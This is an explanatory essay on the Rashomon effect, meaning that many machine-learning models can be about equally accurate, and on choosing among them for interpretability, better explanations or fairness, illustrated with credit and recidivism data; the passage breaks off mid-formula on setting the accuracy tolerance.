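# Choosing among equally accurate machine-learning models for interpretability, better explanations and fairness

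## What it means for many models to be equally accurate

Lenders, hospitals and courts use machine learning to predict, from records of earlier cases, whether a borrower will repay, a patient will return to hospital, or a defendant will be arrested again. Developers usually try several methods, measure how often each is right, and keep the best. On many data sets, this produces a large number of quite different models that are about equally accurate. They may use different variables, give the same person different decisions, and treat groups of people differently. Developers can therefore choose among them for some other quality, such as being readable or treating two groups more evenly.

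A lender wants to predict which borrowers will default on their loans. It has records of past borrowers, each with some input variables (length of credit history, late payments, debts) and an outcome, which is whether the borrower defaulted. Learning from records that include the outcomes is called supervised learning. A model is a function that takes the inputs and returns a prediction. A model class is the set of models the lender will consider, such as all decision trees (flowcharts of yes-or-no questions) up to a certain size. A loss function scores how wrong a prediction is. The simplest one gives 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, so the average loss is the error rate. Training searches the class for a model with low average loss on past records. A flexible model can fit quirks of the training records that will not recur, so the lender then checks the model on held-out data,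 which are records it did not use to train or choose the model.

### Breiman's observation

This recipe doesn't guarantee a single best model. Statisticians had pointed this out before, but the Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman named it the Rashomon effect in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell very different stories.

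His simplest example is a linear regression in which the analyst wants the best equation that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and generally many of them give an error within 1% of the lowest. He wrote out three such equations as an illustration, and only variable 8 appears in more than one. He had seen the same thing with other methods. Removing a random 2 or 3% of the training data could give him a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points, he found 32 distinct solutions of about equal accuracy.

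Breiman used the effect to warn statisticians who fit a model and then draw conclusions from it about how nature works. Two of them could fit different models to the same data, pass all the standard checks, and reach opposite conclusions. He also believed that accurate prediction generally needs complicated models. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) accepts the warning but rejects the claim about complicated models, at least where chance plays a large part in the outcomes. She argues that a problem with many good models is likely to have some simple ones, and that Breiman lacked the computing power to find them.

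### The Rashomon set

The formal version is short. Write H for the model class, L(h) for the average loss of a model h on the training data, and L(best) for the lowest loss that any model in H achieves. The Rashomon set is then

all h in H such that L(h) ≤ L(best) + ε.

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives essentially this definition. The tolerance ε is how much worse than the best model a model can perform and still count as equally good. If the best model errs on 27% of cases and ε is 0.01, the set contains every model in the class that errs on at most 28%. The models in the set are the "good models". The choice of ε depends on both statistical and practical considerations.

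A model is good only relative to a class of models, a loss function and a data set. The class can be narrow, such as trees of a fixed depth, or it can include linear functions, trees and other types. The benchmark can vary too. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) compare models with a reference model fixed in advance, such as a flowchart an emergency room already uses to judge how badly someone is injured. They also distinguish the set of good models one can compute, using losses on a sample, from the set one would like to know, which depends on expected losses over the whole population.

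Other writers use "competing models" or "ε-level set" to mean much the same thing. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, find the usual definition too narrow because it is based on loss alone. They count two models as indistinguishable only if both perform similarly on every measure the developer has set as a requirement. That seems right for a lender who cares about ranking applicants by risk as well as about the error rate.

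### A credit example

FICO, the American credit-scoring company, released a data set for a public competition in 2018. It covers about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit lines, with 23 variables from credit bureau files. The outcome is whether the customer fell at least 90 days behind on payments within 24 months of opening the account. In the cleaned copy on OpenML, *FICO-HELOC-cleaned* (2023), 52% of the 9,871 rows belong to the larger outcome class, so a rule that predicts that class for everybody is 52% accurate.

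Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, built an interpretable model for these data, the two-layer additive risk model, which combines ten small scores into a final one. They compared it with many standard methods. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, took seven of the results and, for four of the methods, also measured how much the model depends on particular variables. The accuracy figures below are averages over ten held-out portions of the data, with standard deviations. The last three columns give the permutation importance, which is the factor by which the loss grows after shuffling a variable's values among the applicants. A value of 1 means the model does not rely on the variable, and 1.18 means the loss rises by 18%.

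| Method | Test accuracy | External risk estimate | Credit inquiries, last 6 months | Revolving credit burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (a vote among many trees) | 69.7% ± 1.7 | – | – | – |
| Support vector machine, straight boundary | 72.0% ± 2.9 | – | – | – |
| Neural network, 8 layers | 72.2% ± 2.2 | – | – | – |
| Boosted trees (each corrects the earlier ones) | 72.3% ± 2.4 | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
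| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 72.7% ± 2.3 | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) | 73.1% ± 2.3 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% ± 2.0 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The boosted trees rely on the external risk estimate, which summarizes other risk markers. Logistic regression hardly uses that estimate and depends heavily on the revolving credit burden, roughly the share of a credit limit that the customer has drawn. The additive model does not depend on that burden at all. An analyst who fitted only the logistic regression would report that card balances matter most of the three variables, while one who fitted only the additive model would report that they do not matter.

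"Equally accurate" is a loose description of this table. With a tolerance of one percentage point, only logistic regression joins the additive model. With two points, every method except the random forest does. Rudin and colleagues place all seven in one Rashomon set, which requires a tolerance of more than four points. The overlapping ± ranges do not prove the methods equal, because a hard portion of the data can lower every method's score at once. Chen and colleagues compared the methods portion by portion and found the additive model significantly better than both the random forest and the boosted trees. Data preparation also mattered, because they had first cut each variable into ranges, and logistic regression on the raw variables reached only 69.9%, a bigger drop than the whole spread among the top six methods. The main finding still holds, since the four models whose reliance was measured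 lie within 1.5 points of one another and depend on different things.

### When good models disagree about people

Models can rely on different variables and still make the same prediction for every applicant. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) defines a problem as having predictive multiplicity when at least one good model gives at least one person a different prediction from the baseline, the model that the developer would normally deploy. The paper measures the severity of predictive multiplicity in two ways.

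*Ambiguity* is the share of people for whom some good model contradicts the baseline. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that would change if the developer replaced the baseline with one other good model. In symbols, with h₀ for the baseline, n people, and 1[…] equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₕ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

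Ambiguity and discrepancy differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. Ambiguity allows a different competing model for each person, while discrepancy requires a single competing model to produce all the changes. Ambiguity is therefore always at least as large as discrepancy.

Suppose there are ten people and three good models, each right about eight of the ten. The reference model is the baseline.

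| Person | Reference | Second model | Third model | Does a rival contradict the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | wrong | yes, the second |
| 2 | wrong | right | right | yes, both |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | yes, the second |
| 4 | right | wrong | right | yes, the second |
| 5 | right | right | wrong | yes, the third |
| 6 to 10 | right | right | right | no |

The second model differs from the reference on persons 1, 2, 3 and 4. The third differs only on persons 2 and 5. It and the reference are both wrong about person 1, so they make the same prediction, because the outcome is yes-or-no. The larger of the two counts is four out of ten, so discrepancy is 0.4. Five people receive a conflicting prediction from at least one of the other two models, so ambiguity is 0.5. All three models have an error rate of 20%, but for half of these people the prediction depends on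 which model the developer deploys.

Discrepancy can be at most twice the baseline's error rate plus ε. Two models can disagree about a yes-or-no outcome only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreements cannot outnumber their combined mistakes. Here the limit is 2 × 0.2 + 0 = 0.4, and the second model reaches it because its mistakes fall on different people from the reference's. Ambiguity can exceed this limit. Marx and colleagues construct a case with 100 data points and four equally good linear models, each wrong about a different 25. Any two of the models disagree on 50 points, and no point gets the same prediction from all four.

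The figures for real data are less extreme but still large. On records behind COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, the best linear model was wrong about roughly a third of people. When Marx and colleagues allowed one extra percentage point of error, they found a discrepancy of 17% and an ambiguity of 44%. Across eight recidivism data sets, ambiguity at that tolerance ranged from 4% to 53%. They got these figures with an optimisation method that searches over all linear models. When they instead looked for competing models in a more ordinary way, by fitting 1,100 logistic regressions with varied settings, they found a discrepancy of only 7% and an ambiguity of only 10% on the same COMPAS data. A low figure from a handful of retrained models is therefore weak evidence that the good models agree.

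The number of good models is a poor guide to how much they conflict. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 neural networks and varied one source of randomness at a time. Changing the starting weights often produced a smaller Rashomon set with more conflict among its networks, whereas changing the order of the training data tended to produce a larger and more consistent set. Models that make the same predictions can also have different explanations. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, cite two credit models that agree on every data point, although one model's explanation points to gender and the other's to income and tax payments.

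### A threat to justification, or freedom to choose

Suppose the lender turns someone down, but an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. Black and colleagues ask why that person should have to accept the first model's decision. The lender can't justify it by the model's accuracy, because the other model is just as accurate. Often nobody made a considered choice between the models. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) describes experiments on image classifiers, medical systems and language models in which the copies of a system usually differed only in their random starting weights. The copies scored almost the same on ordinary tests, but varied much more, sometimes by an order of magnitude, on tests of other practical qualities, such as coping with pixelated images or a different type of camera. Conflicting predictions can also affect some groups more than others. In one of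 the COMPAS data sets, Marx and colleagues found them for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people.

Rudin and colleagues see mostly benefits in the same phenomenon. A developer who has the whole set of good models, rather than just the one a standard algorithm returns, can search it for a model that is simpler or fairer, or one in which predicted risk rises with a known risk factor as an expert would expect. A user who spots a flaw can switch to another good model without setting up a new optimisation problem. Black and colleagues share much of this optimism. If several models are equally accurate, a developer can favour other values without losing accuracy, and can no longer use accuracy as an excuse for neglecting them.

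The two attitudes are compatible, and choosing for a stated reason partly answers the rejected applicant, since the lender can at least say why it uses this model. But a second criterion may not single out one model. When Marx and colleagues tried to break the tie on COMPAS by asking for the smallest gap in accuracy between African-Americans and everyone else, 102 competing models still came within 1% of the best on that criterion too. A developer can also abuse the freedom to choose by hunting for a model with respectable-looking inputs that reproduces the same troubling predictions. Marx and colleagues accept a second criterion when it is a real goal, and object when it is used only to make the conflict disappear.

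*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes two notable goals for searching the Rashomon set: finding less discriminatory models and resolving arbitrary decisions. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) focuses on the second goal and describes corrections that reduce disagreement among models but lose some accuracy.

Developers can use this freedom in three main ways. They can look for an interpretable model, whose full reasoning a person can read and follow, such as the additive model in the credit table, which also had the highest accuracy. They can improve explanations by checking how much any good model must rely on a given variable, or by picking a model under which rejected applicants could realistically make the changes needed for approval. They can also look for a fairer model, such as one that approves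 two groups at more similar rates while predicting default about as well.

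## Judging whether an equally accurate model with the wanted property exists

A developer looking for a readable or fairer model among the good ones does not know in advance whether one exists, and the search can take a lot of computation. Finding the best small decision tree, or the best point score with whole-number weights, is generally NP-hard, and the running time of exact methods can grow very fast with the number of variables. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, asked whether a developer can judge before searching how likely such a model is to exist. Their argument starts from how many good models there are, and it is the basis for Rudin's claim that a simple model is likely to exist when there are many good ones.

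### The share of models that are good

The Rashomon ratio is the number of models in the Rashomon set divided by the number in the whole class. If a class holds a million trees and 500 of them lie within the tolerance, the ratio is 0.05%. For models with continuous weights, the ratio uses volumes instead of counts. Like the set itself, the ratio depends on the data, class, loss and tolerance. For example, adding useless variables creates many more models but hardly any good ones, so the ratio falls.

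Even a small ratio could be enough for the good set to contain a simple model. Suppose the ratio is r and N simple models are scattered at random through the class. Each one falls outside the good set with probability 1 − r, so all of them do with probability (1 − r)^N. With 100,000 simple models, a ratio of 0.0053% brings that probability below 1%. With 1,000, the ratio has to be 0.53%. Semenova, Rudin and Parr call the random scatter artificial because real simple models are not a random draw from the complex ones. Their main theorem replaces it with an assumption about distance.

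### The packing argument

The theorem concerns a complex class of models, such as boosted trees, and a simple class inside it, such as single trees. The distance between two models measures how much their outputs differ across the possible inputs.

1. Assume that every good complex model has a simple model within distance δ of it.
2. Pick as many good models as possible, subject to the rule that any two of them lie more than 2δ apart. The largest possible number is the packing number.
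3. Draw a ball of radius δ around each one. The balls cannot overlap, because their centres are too far apart.
4. By the assumption, each ball contains a simple model. No model can sit in two balls, so there are at least as many simple models as balls.

The simple models must also be accurate, so the theorem requires that the losses of any two models differ by at most a constant K times the distance between them. A simple model's loss is then at most Kδ above that of its complex neighbour. If the neighbour is already at the edge of the tolerance, the simple model can fall slightly outside it, so the tolerance needs a margin of Kδ unless the whole ball lies inside the good set.

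Suppose the models lie along a line and the good ones fill an interval of length 1. With δ = 0.05, each ball covers a length of 0.1, so ten balls fit side by side and the interval contains at least ten simple models. If the good models fill only half of that interval, the guaranteed number drops to five. If the simple class is so coarse that δ has to be 0.6, no ball fits inside the interval, and the argument no longer guarantees that any good model is simple.

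The size of the whole class doesn't affect this count. Lengthening the line from 2 units to 2 million would make the Rashomon ratio a million times smaller, but the interval would still hold ten simple models. The theorem therefore depends on how widely the good models spread and how closely the simple class approximates them, and the ratio is only a rough proxy for this.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr also tested the idea on 38 classification data sets from a public repository. They ran five algorithms on each: logistic regression, CART (which grows a decision tree one split at a time), random forests, boosted trees, and a support vector machine with a curved boundary. They estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling 250,000 decision trees of depth seven per data split, with a tolerance of five percentage points. Where the ratio was comparatively large, the five algorithms performed within about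 five points of one another, and their test accuracy was within about five points of their training accuracy.

A "large" ratio here is about 10⁻³⁷ %. A tree of depth seven has 128 leaves, and the class includes every way of labelling them yes or no, almost all of them absurd. The sampler drew only trees whose leaves were labelled according to the training data, then multiplied the result by 2⁻¹²⁸ to correct for this, so it could return at most 2.9 × 10⁻³⁷ %. A data set on credit card defaults reached that ceiling, meaning practically every sampled tree was good. These ratios can rank data sets, but they can't be used in the random-scatter calculation above, which would then need more than 10³⁹ simple models. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, attributes ratios above 10% to the 2022 paper, which does not match that paper's measurements.

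### From noisy outcomes to simpler models

Estimating the ratio is laborious, so it would help to predict from the kind of problem whether there will be many good models. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) suggest using noise in the outcomes to predict this. They call an outcome noisy if people with identical inputs can have different outcomes. For example, whether somebody commits a crime within two years of leaving prison depends partly on events that have not happened yet, such as finding a job. Clerical errors add more noise. The paper describes four steps that lead from noise to simpler models.

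Noise first makes the loss more variable. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases, and 20% of the labels are then flipped at random. Its error rate becomes 0.10 × (1 − 0.4) + 0.20 = 26%. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, its variance is the error rate times one minus the error rate, so it rises from 0.09 to about 0.19.

When the loss varies more, performance on the training data is a worse guide to performance on new data. The paper gives an upper limit on the difference between the two, and the main term of that limit grows with the square root of the variance. In the example, that term would grow by a factor of about 1.5.

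A developer who checks models on held-out data notices this overfitting and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees. The simpler class tends to have a larger Rashomon ratio, because making trees one level deeper adds many new trees, most of them bad. This is because good shallow trees have many bad extensions, while bad shallow trees have few good ones.

| Step | What the paper proves | What its experiments show |
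|---|---|---|
| Noise raises the variance of the loss | True for right-or-wrong loss under uniform label flips, and under some less regular kinds of noise | – |
| Higher variance widens the gap between training and test performance | The upper limit on the gap rises, which does not prove that the gap itself does | The gap grew with added noise for CART trees of fixed depth on four data sets |
| The developer moves to a simpler class | Nothing, since this step is about what people do | Cross-validation (repeated checks on held-out portions) chose shallower CART trees, and fewer trees in boosted models |
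| The simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio | True for fully grown trees on yes-or-no variables, under two assumptions | The ratio fell with depth for trees on 14 data sets; a related ratio fell with the number of variables for linear models on six |

The two assumptions in the last row are that every leaf of every good tree classifies clearly more cases correctly than incorrectly, and that the data include enough variables too poor to build a good tree from. Semenova, Chen and colleagues consider both typical in practice. For ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, they prove more directly that adding random noise to the input variables raises the Rashomon ratio.

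The Rashomon ratio in the last step compares models only with the best one in their own class, so a class in which every model is equally poor has a ratio of 100%. A larger ratio among shallow trees therefore does not show that shallow trees are as accurate as deep ones. The evidence for that comes from the third step, where the simpler class does better on held-out data.

In a further experiment, Semenova, Chen and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 data sets and counted the good trees of depth four. On average, the number rose with noise. The model class stayed the same, so this effect does not depend on a developer choosing a simpler one. Part of the reason is that random label flips shrink the differences between models' error rates. For example, if two models have error rates of 10% and 14%, flipping 20% of the labels raises them to 26% and 28.4%, reducing the difference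 from 4 points to 2.4. With a tolerance of three points, the weaker model now counts as good. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for a general link between noise and the number of good models comes more from experiments than from tight theory.

Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, worked out how much simpler the best model becomes. Many methods for small trees minimise the error rate plus a penalty λ for each leaf. When chance flips a share ρ of the labels, every model's error rate L becomes (1 − 2ρ)L + ρ. Minimising that plus the penalty picks the same model as using the clean labels with a penalty of

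λ / (1 − 2ρ).

If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf must correct at least 1% of cases to be worth adding. With 30% of labels flipped, the effective penalty rises to 0.025, so the leaf must correct at least 2.5% of cases, measured on the original labels. The best model under noise is therefore no more complex than the best model without it. The result covers any model class with this kind of loss and penalty, including rule lists and point scores. It assumes that every label is equally likely to be flipped, and it applies to the average over many draws of the noise, whereas a developer has only one draw. In a summary of the work, Boner and colleagues list eight data sets on recidivism and credit on which trees with only four to ten leaves match the accuracy of black-box models.

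### Where the argument fails

The argument doesn't help when a complicated rule produces the labels without noise. Suppose the label is "yes" whenever an odd number of ten switches are on. A decision tree must separate all 1,024 combinations to get this right, and a tree that ignores even one switch is right only half the time. The good set is then tiny and contains no small trees. Rudin and colleagues accept that such cases are easy to construct, but they think most real tabular data (data in rows and columns, like a lender's records) are different.

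They use the same reasoning to explain why imitating a model is harder than replacing it. A developer may try to explain a complex model by fitting a small tree to its outputs. The model always gives the same output for the same inputs, so its outputs contain no noise and the tree has to reproduce every quirk of the model. A poor imitation is therefore weak evidence about whether a small tree could predict the real outcomes well.

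The argument also fails if the simple class can't get close to the complex one, as in the toy case with δ = 0.6. In Rudin's example, the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, but a linear model has to change its score by the same amount for every year of age. An additive model, which gives each variable its own curve, can fit this pattern and is still easy to read. Rudin thinks this explains much of the disagreement with Breiman, whose idea of a simple model seems to have covered only linear models and CART trees.

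Semenova, Rudin and Parr found comparatively large ratios even on two data sets with little noise, voting records and HTRU_2. Rudin and colleagues explain such cases by noting that when the classes are far apart, many different boundaries separate them.

### Is there a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability?

Rudin and colleagues conclude that many domains have no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and that interpretable models should be the default for many high-stakes decisions. Their claim is about tabular data with noisy outcomes. Practitioners noticed the pattern early. Rudin recalls that Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), replied to Breiman in 2001 with a case in which every model with 27 to 36 variables did equally well on test data. Hoadley's scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman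 called the case an exception. Rudin later found that neither boosting nor support vector machines improved on logistic regression for predicting manhole fires in New York.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compares an explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model, with several black boxes. On one version of the data, the additive model scored 0.8430, against 0.8439 for CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, and 0.8440 for TabICL, a large network pretrained for tabular data. The additive model was no worse than any rival under the 0.005 margin the study had set in advance. It also made predictions for 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took over 19 minutes.

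Standard interpretable methods can, however, lose accuracy even on tabular data. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network, itself designed to be interpretable, that beat the other interpretable models on nearly all the tabular data sets tested. Logistic regression matched it on one. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks, in which ensembles (combinations of many models) were slightly more accurate than decision trees and lists. It also describes a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off, and found that interpretable models were not automatically easier to explain.

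The choice of interpretable method also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 such methods on 216 tabular data sets. Those that explicitly optimise for small models took significantly longer to train. When the outcome was a number, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression (a search for a short formula) performed best, and characteristics of the data predicted how the methods ranked. So if one interpretable model performs poorly, others are still worth trying.

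Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate on images and text, and explains this by the lack of noise, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair. This explanation works reasonably well for images but less well for language. Predicting the next word is a noisy problem because the preceding words rarely determine it, yet large networks do far better at it than small readable models.

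The distance assumption seems to explain these cases better than noise does. There are many good image models. Parikh describes work by Feng and colleagues in which equally accurate networks recognise a tiger in different ways, such as by its stripes, its hunting behaviour or the jungle around it. But a tree that asks a few questions about single pixels would not come close to any of them. A large set of good models doesn't help someone who wants a small, readable one if every model in the set is far from the simple class.

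The evidence suggests that, on tabular data with noisy outcomes, a modern interpretable model will usually come within a point or so of the best black box. The evidence doesn't support a general law, and noise alone doesn't guarantee a gap this small.

### Why there are so many good models

The reason many models are equally accurate also matters, because some ties disappear with more data. Parikh sorts the causes into statistical (small samples and noise), structural and procedural ones. With few records, models that differ in accuracy can look the same, but more data will eventually separate them. A simple model that ties with a complex one on 1,000 cases may therefore fall behind on 100,000. A developer can get some warning by training both on growing portions of the data and checking whether the gap widens.

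Some causes of equally accurate models are structural, and collecting more records does not remove them. Some loss functions have several separate low points, each corresponding to a different model. Missing variables can also leave the data consistent with several explanations of how the outcome arises, and choosing between them requires new measurements, experiments or further assumptions.

Procedural causes lie in the developer's methods, such as using random starting points, stopping training early, or restricting the class of models. Ganesh and colleagues divide these choices into intentional, conventional and arbitrary ones. Picking a simpler model so that people can read it is intentional, using a popular method without checking that it suits the problem is conventional, and picking a random seed is arbitrary. A developer can aim for a wanted property only through an intentional choice.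 With arbitrary choices, the developer has to train several models and check whether any of them has the property.

A large count of good models can also be misleading. Parikh notes that swapping the neurons within one layer of a neural network, along with their connections, leaves its behaviour unchanged. A layer of ten neurons therefore has 3,628,800 equivalent versions, and a developer who counts weight settings could count the same function millions of times. Counting distinct sets of predictions avoids this.

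### Comparing several kinds of algorithm

The easiest check is to run several different kinds of algorithm and compare them on held-out data. Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest that if all of them perform similarly and none overfits, the set of equally accurate models is probably large and a search for a simpler one is likely to succeed. If they perform differently, the developer may need a more complex class of model.

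The check provides only suggestive evidence. In the experiments, algorithms performed similarly when the ratio was large, but the check uses similar performance to infer a large ratio, and that inference is sometimes wrong. On data sets of banknotes and of handwritten fours and nines, all five algorithms were accurate although the measured ratio was tiny. The measured ratio may be misleading here, since the authors warn that depth-seven trees may be a poor stand-in for other models on image data.

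When several algorithms reach similar accuracy, it matters which ones they are. If logistic regression is as accurate as boosted trees, the developer already has a fairly simple model and needs no theorem to show that one exists. If only the black-box models match one another, there is less reason to expect an equally accurate simple model. Poor accuracy from CART is only weak evidence against an accurate simple tree, because CART picks each split without looking ahead. Rudin and colleagues report that it rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set, even after many runs on different samples of the data.

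One recommended approach is to measure how accurate black-box models are and then try to match them with recent interpretable methods. On the FICO credit data, one such method took 8.1 seconds to find a decision tree with seven leaves and about 72% accuracy. For tables of that size, trying to find a suitable model is often easier than predicting whether one exists. Prediction is more useful when the dataset is large, the wanted model has to meet many conditions, or a regulator needs to judge a claim that no simple model would be good enough.

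### Why a fairer model does not follow

Rudin and colleagues go further and suggest that knowing the outcomes are noisy is enough to tell whether "simpler and/or fairer" accurate models will exist. The packing argument does not support the claim about fairer models. It would need a fair model within distance δ of every good model, but a good model that is far from fair has no fair model that close.

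Suppose two groups each make up half of a lender's applicants, and a good model approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other, a selection-rate disparity of 20 points. Another model that changes at most 5% of all decisions (δ = 0.05) can shrink this gap by at most 10 points, even if every change helps to close it, so no model within that distance is fair. Small trees can be close to complex trees because they approximate the same predictions, but removing a large disparity requires different predictions.

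Noise can still help, depending on which applicants have uncertain outcomes and how uncertain those outcomes are. If an applicant has a 55% chance of repaying, reversing the approval raises the expected number of mistakes by only 0.1. A tolerance of one percentage point then lets the lender reverse decisions on up to 10% of applicants. That could close the 20-point gap if enough people in the right groups are that uncertain and the model class can single them out. If the applicants' chances are all around 90% or 10%, each reversal adds about 0.8 expected mistakes, so the same tolerance allows reversals for only about 1.25% of applicants and closes at most about 2.5 points of the gap.

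A good set could therefore contain thousands of simple models with much the same disparity. Whether fair models cluster in particular parts of the Rashomon set is still underexplored, according to Parikh. Until there is a better theory, a developer who wants a fairer model has to measure the disparity of the good models directly.

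## Setting the accuracy tolerance and finding the models

Before comparing the good models on disparity, size or explanations, a developer has to decide how much extra loss to tolerate and then find the models within that limit. An algorithm can often list all of them if they are small, readable models, but for most other kinds the developer has to work with a sample.

### Absolute and relative tolerances

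A tolerance can be absolute or relative. Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *CASHomon Sets*, cover both with one formula:

ε = ε_abs + ε_rel × (loss of the reference model)

One of the two terms is normally zero. An absolute tolerance of one percentage point allows a model one more mistake per 100 cases than the reference model, whatever the problem. A relative tolerance of 5% allows 1.4 more per 100 if the reference model is wrong on 28% of cases, but only 0.1 more if it is wrong on 2%.

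In the credit table, the best model has an error rate of 26.2%. A relative tolerance of 5% puts the limit at 27.5%, which lets in logistic regression and the support vector machine with a curved boundary. At 10%, the limit rises to 28.8%, and every method except the random forest is within it.

Algorithms that list trees usually apply a relative tolerance to a score, which is the error rate plus a penalty for each leaf. The tolerance can therefore exclude a tree that is more accurate than some of those it includes. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per leaf and the best tree has seven leaves and an error rate of 28%, giving a score of 0.35. A tolerance of 10% allows scores up to 0.385. A four-leaf tree with an error rate of 34.5% then qualifies, but a 14-leaf tree with an error rate of 25% does not. A developer who has promised a certain level of accuracy should also filter the list by error rate.

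### The loss, the reference model and the data

In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) show how strongly a threshold can restrict the kinds of model accepted. They trained 85 models from six families, including linear models, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, on two data sets. They accepted every model whose mean squared error was within 15% of the best. For Californian house prices, the best error was 0.200, so the limit was 0.230. Only 16 models met it, all of them boosted trees. For wine quality ratings, 27 models qualified: 16 random forests and 11 boosted trees.

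On the housing data, raising the tolerance above about 10% added no models to the set of 16. The researchers list four boosting designs and trained each method that involves randomness with four seeds, so the 16 models are probably four designs, each trained four times. The count is therefore a poor guide to how much choice a developer has.

The models that a percentage tolerance admits also depend on the loss it applies to. Spieker and colleagues' 15% tolerance on mean squared error admits the same models as a tolerance of about 7% on its square root, because √1.15 is about 1.07.

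The choice of reference model also matters, because a wider class can have a better best model, which makes it harder for simple models to qualify. Ewald and colleagues compared boosted trees, neural networks, support vector machines, penalised linear models and single trees, and used the best model of any kind as the reference. They measured loss with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, and set a relative tolerance of 5%. Of the three data sets they discuss in detail, the good set included optimised sparse trees for COMPAS but not for breast cancer or car evaluation. The choice of loss may partly explain this, because a small tree gives every case in a leaf the same probability, which can hurt its Brier score more than its accuracy.

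*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses a reference model that performs satisfactorily but need not be the best. This suits a lender that already has an approved model and wants to know which models could replace it.

The same paper measures the loss on test data, whereas listing algorithms use training data. Training loss works reasonably well for small trees, which have little room to overfit. The seven-leaf tree for the FICO data, for example, had about 72% accuracy on both training and test data. Large neural networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, so training loss barely distinguishes them, and developers use held-out data instead. But a developer who picks a model from a set chosen using test data needs fresh data to measure its accuracy.

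Which models meet the tolerance can also depend on whose data the developer uses. In federated learning, several hospitals or banks train a model together without sharing their records. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) distinguishes a global set, whose models meet the tolerance on average, from individual sets for each participant. It also defines a set whose models must meet the tolerance for a chosen share of participants. A model that is half a point worse on average could be five points worse at one small hospital, so it could belong to the global set but not to that hospital's individual set.

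### How large the tolerance should be

The developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up, at most, for interpretability, better explanations or fairness. For a lender with 10,000 applications a year, losing one percentage point of accuracy means 100 more wrong predictions a year. The developer also needs enough test data to tell whether a model's loss of accuracy is within the limit.

Suppose a model is right on 72% of 1,000 test cases. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in this figure, is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000), or about 1.4 points. A comparison of two models on the same cases is more precise, because a hard set of cases lowers both scores. If the models are equally accurate and disagree on 10% of cases, each is right on about half of those. The standard error of the difference is then

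√(0.10 / 1,000) = 0.01, or one percentage point.

Chance alone would produce a gap of more than one point about a third of the time, so a different set of 1,000 cases could change which models fall within a one-point tolerance. With 10,000 cases, the standard error falls to about 0.3 points.

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) set the tolerance at the smallest drop in accuracy that would be statistically significant. They trained 50 neural networks for each combination of five medical imaging tasks and four network designs, 1,000 in all. They measured the drop from the most accurate network in each group of 50, and calculated the limit with Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are exact confidence intervals for an error rate. Only two of the 1,000 networks fell outside the limit, even though accuracy differed by up to 16% within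 one group trained on breast ultrasound images.

This method avoids an arbitrary cut-off such as 1%, but it lets in more models when there is less test data. A 16% difference in accuracy probably matters to patients, even if the test set is too small to prove it is real. A lender that will accept at most one extra point of error, but can't measure a difference that small, needs more test data rather than a wider tolerance. If two models disagree on 10% of cases and get the same number right, about 2,700 test cases are enough to rule out a true loss of accuracy of more than one point with 95% confidence.

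A truly good model can also miss the limit through bad luck. Fisher and colleagues calculate how much wider the tolerance must be to keep this risk below a chosen level δ for any given model, when the reference model is fixed in advance:

extra tolerance = 2B √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

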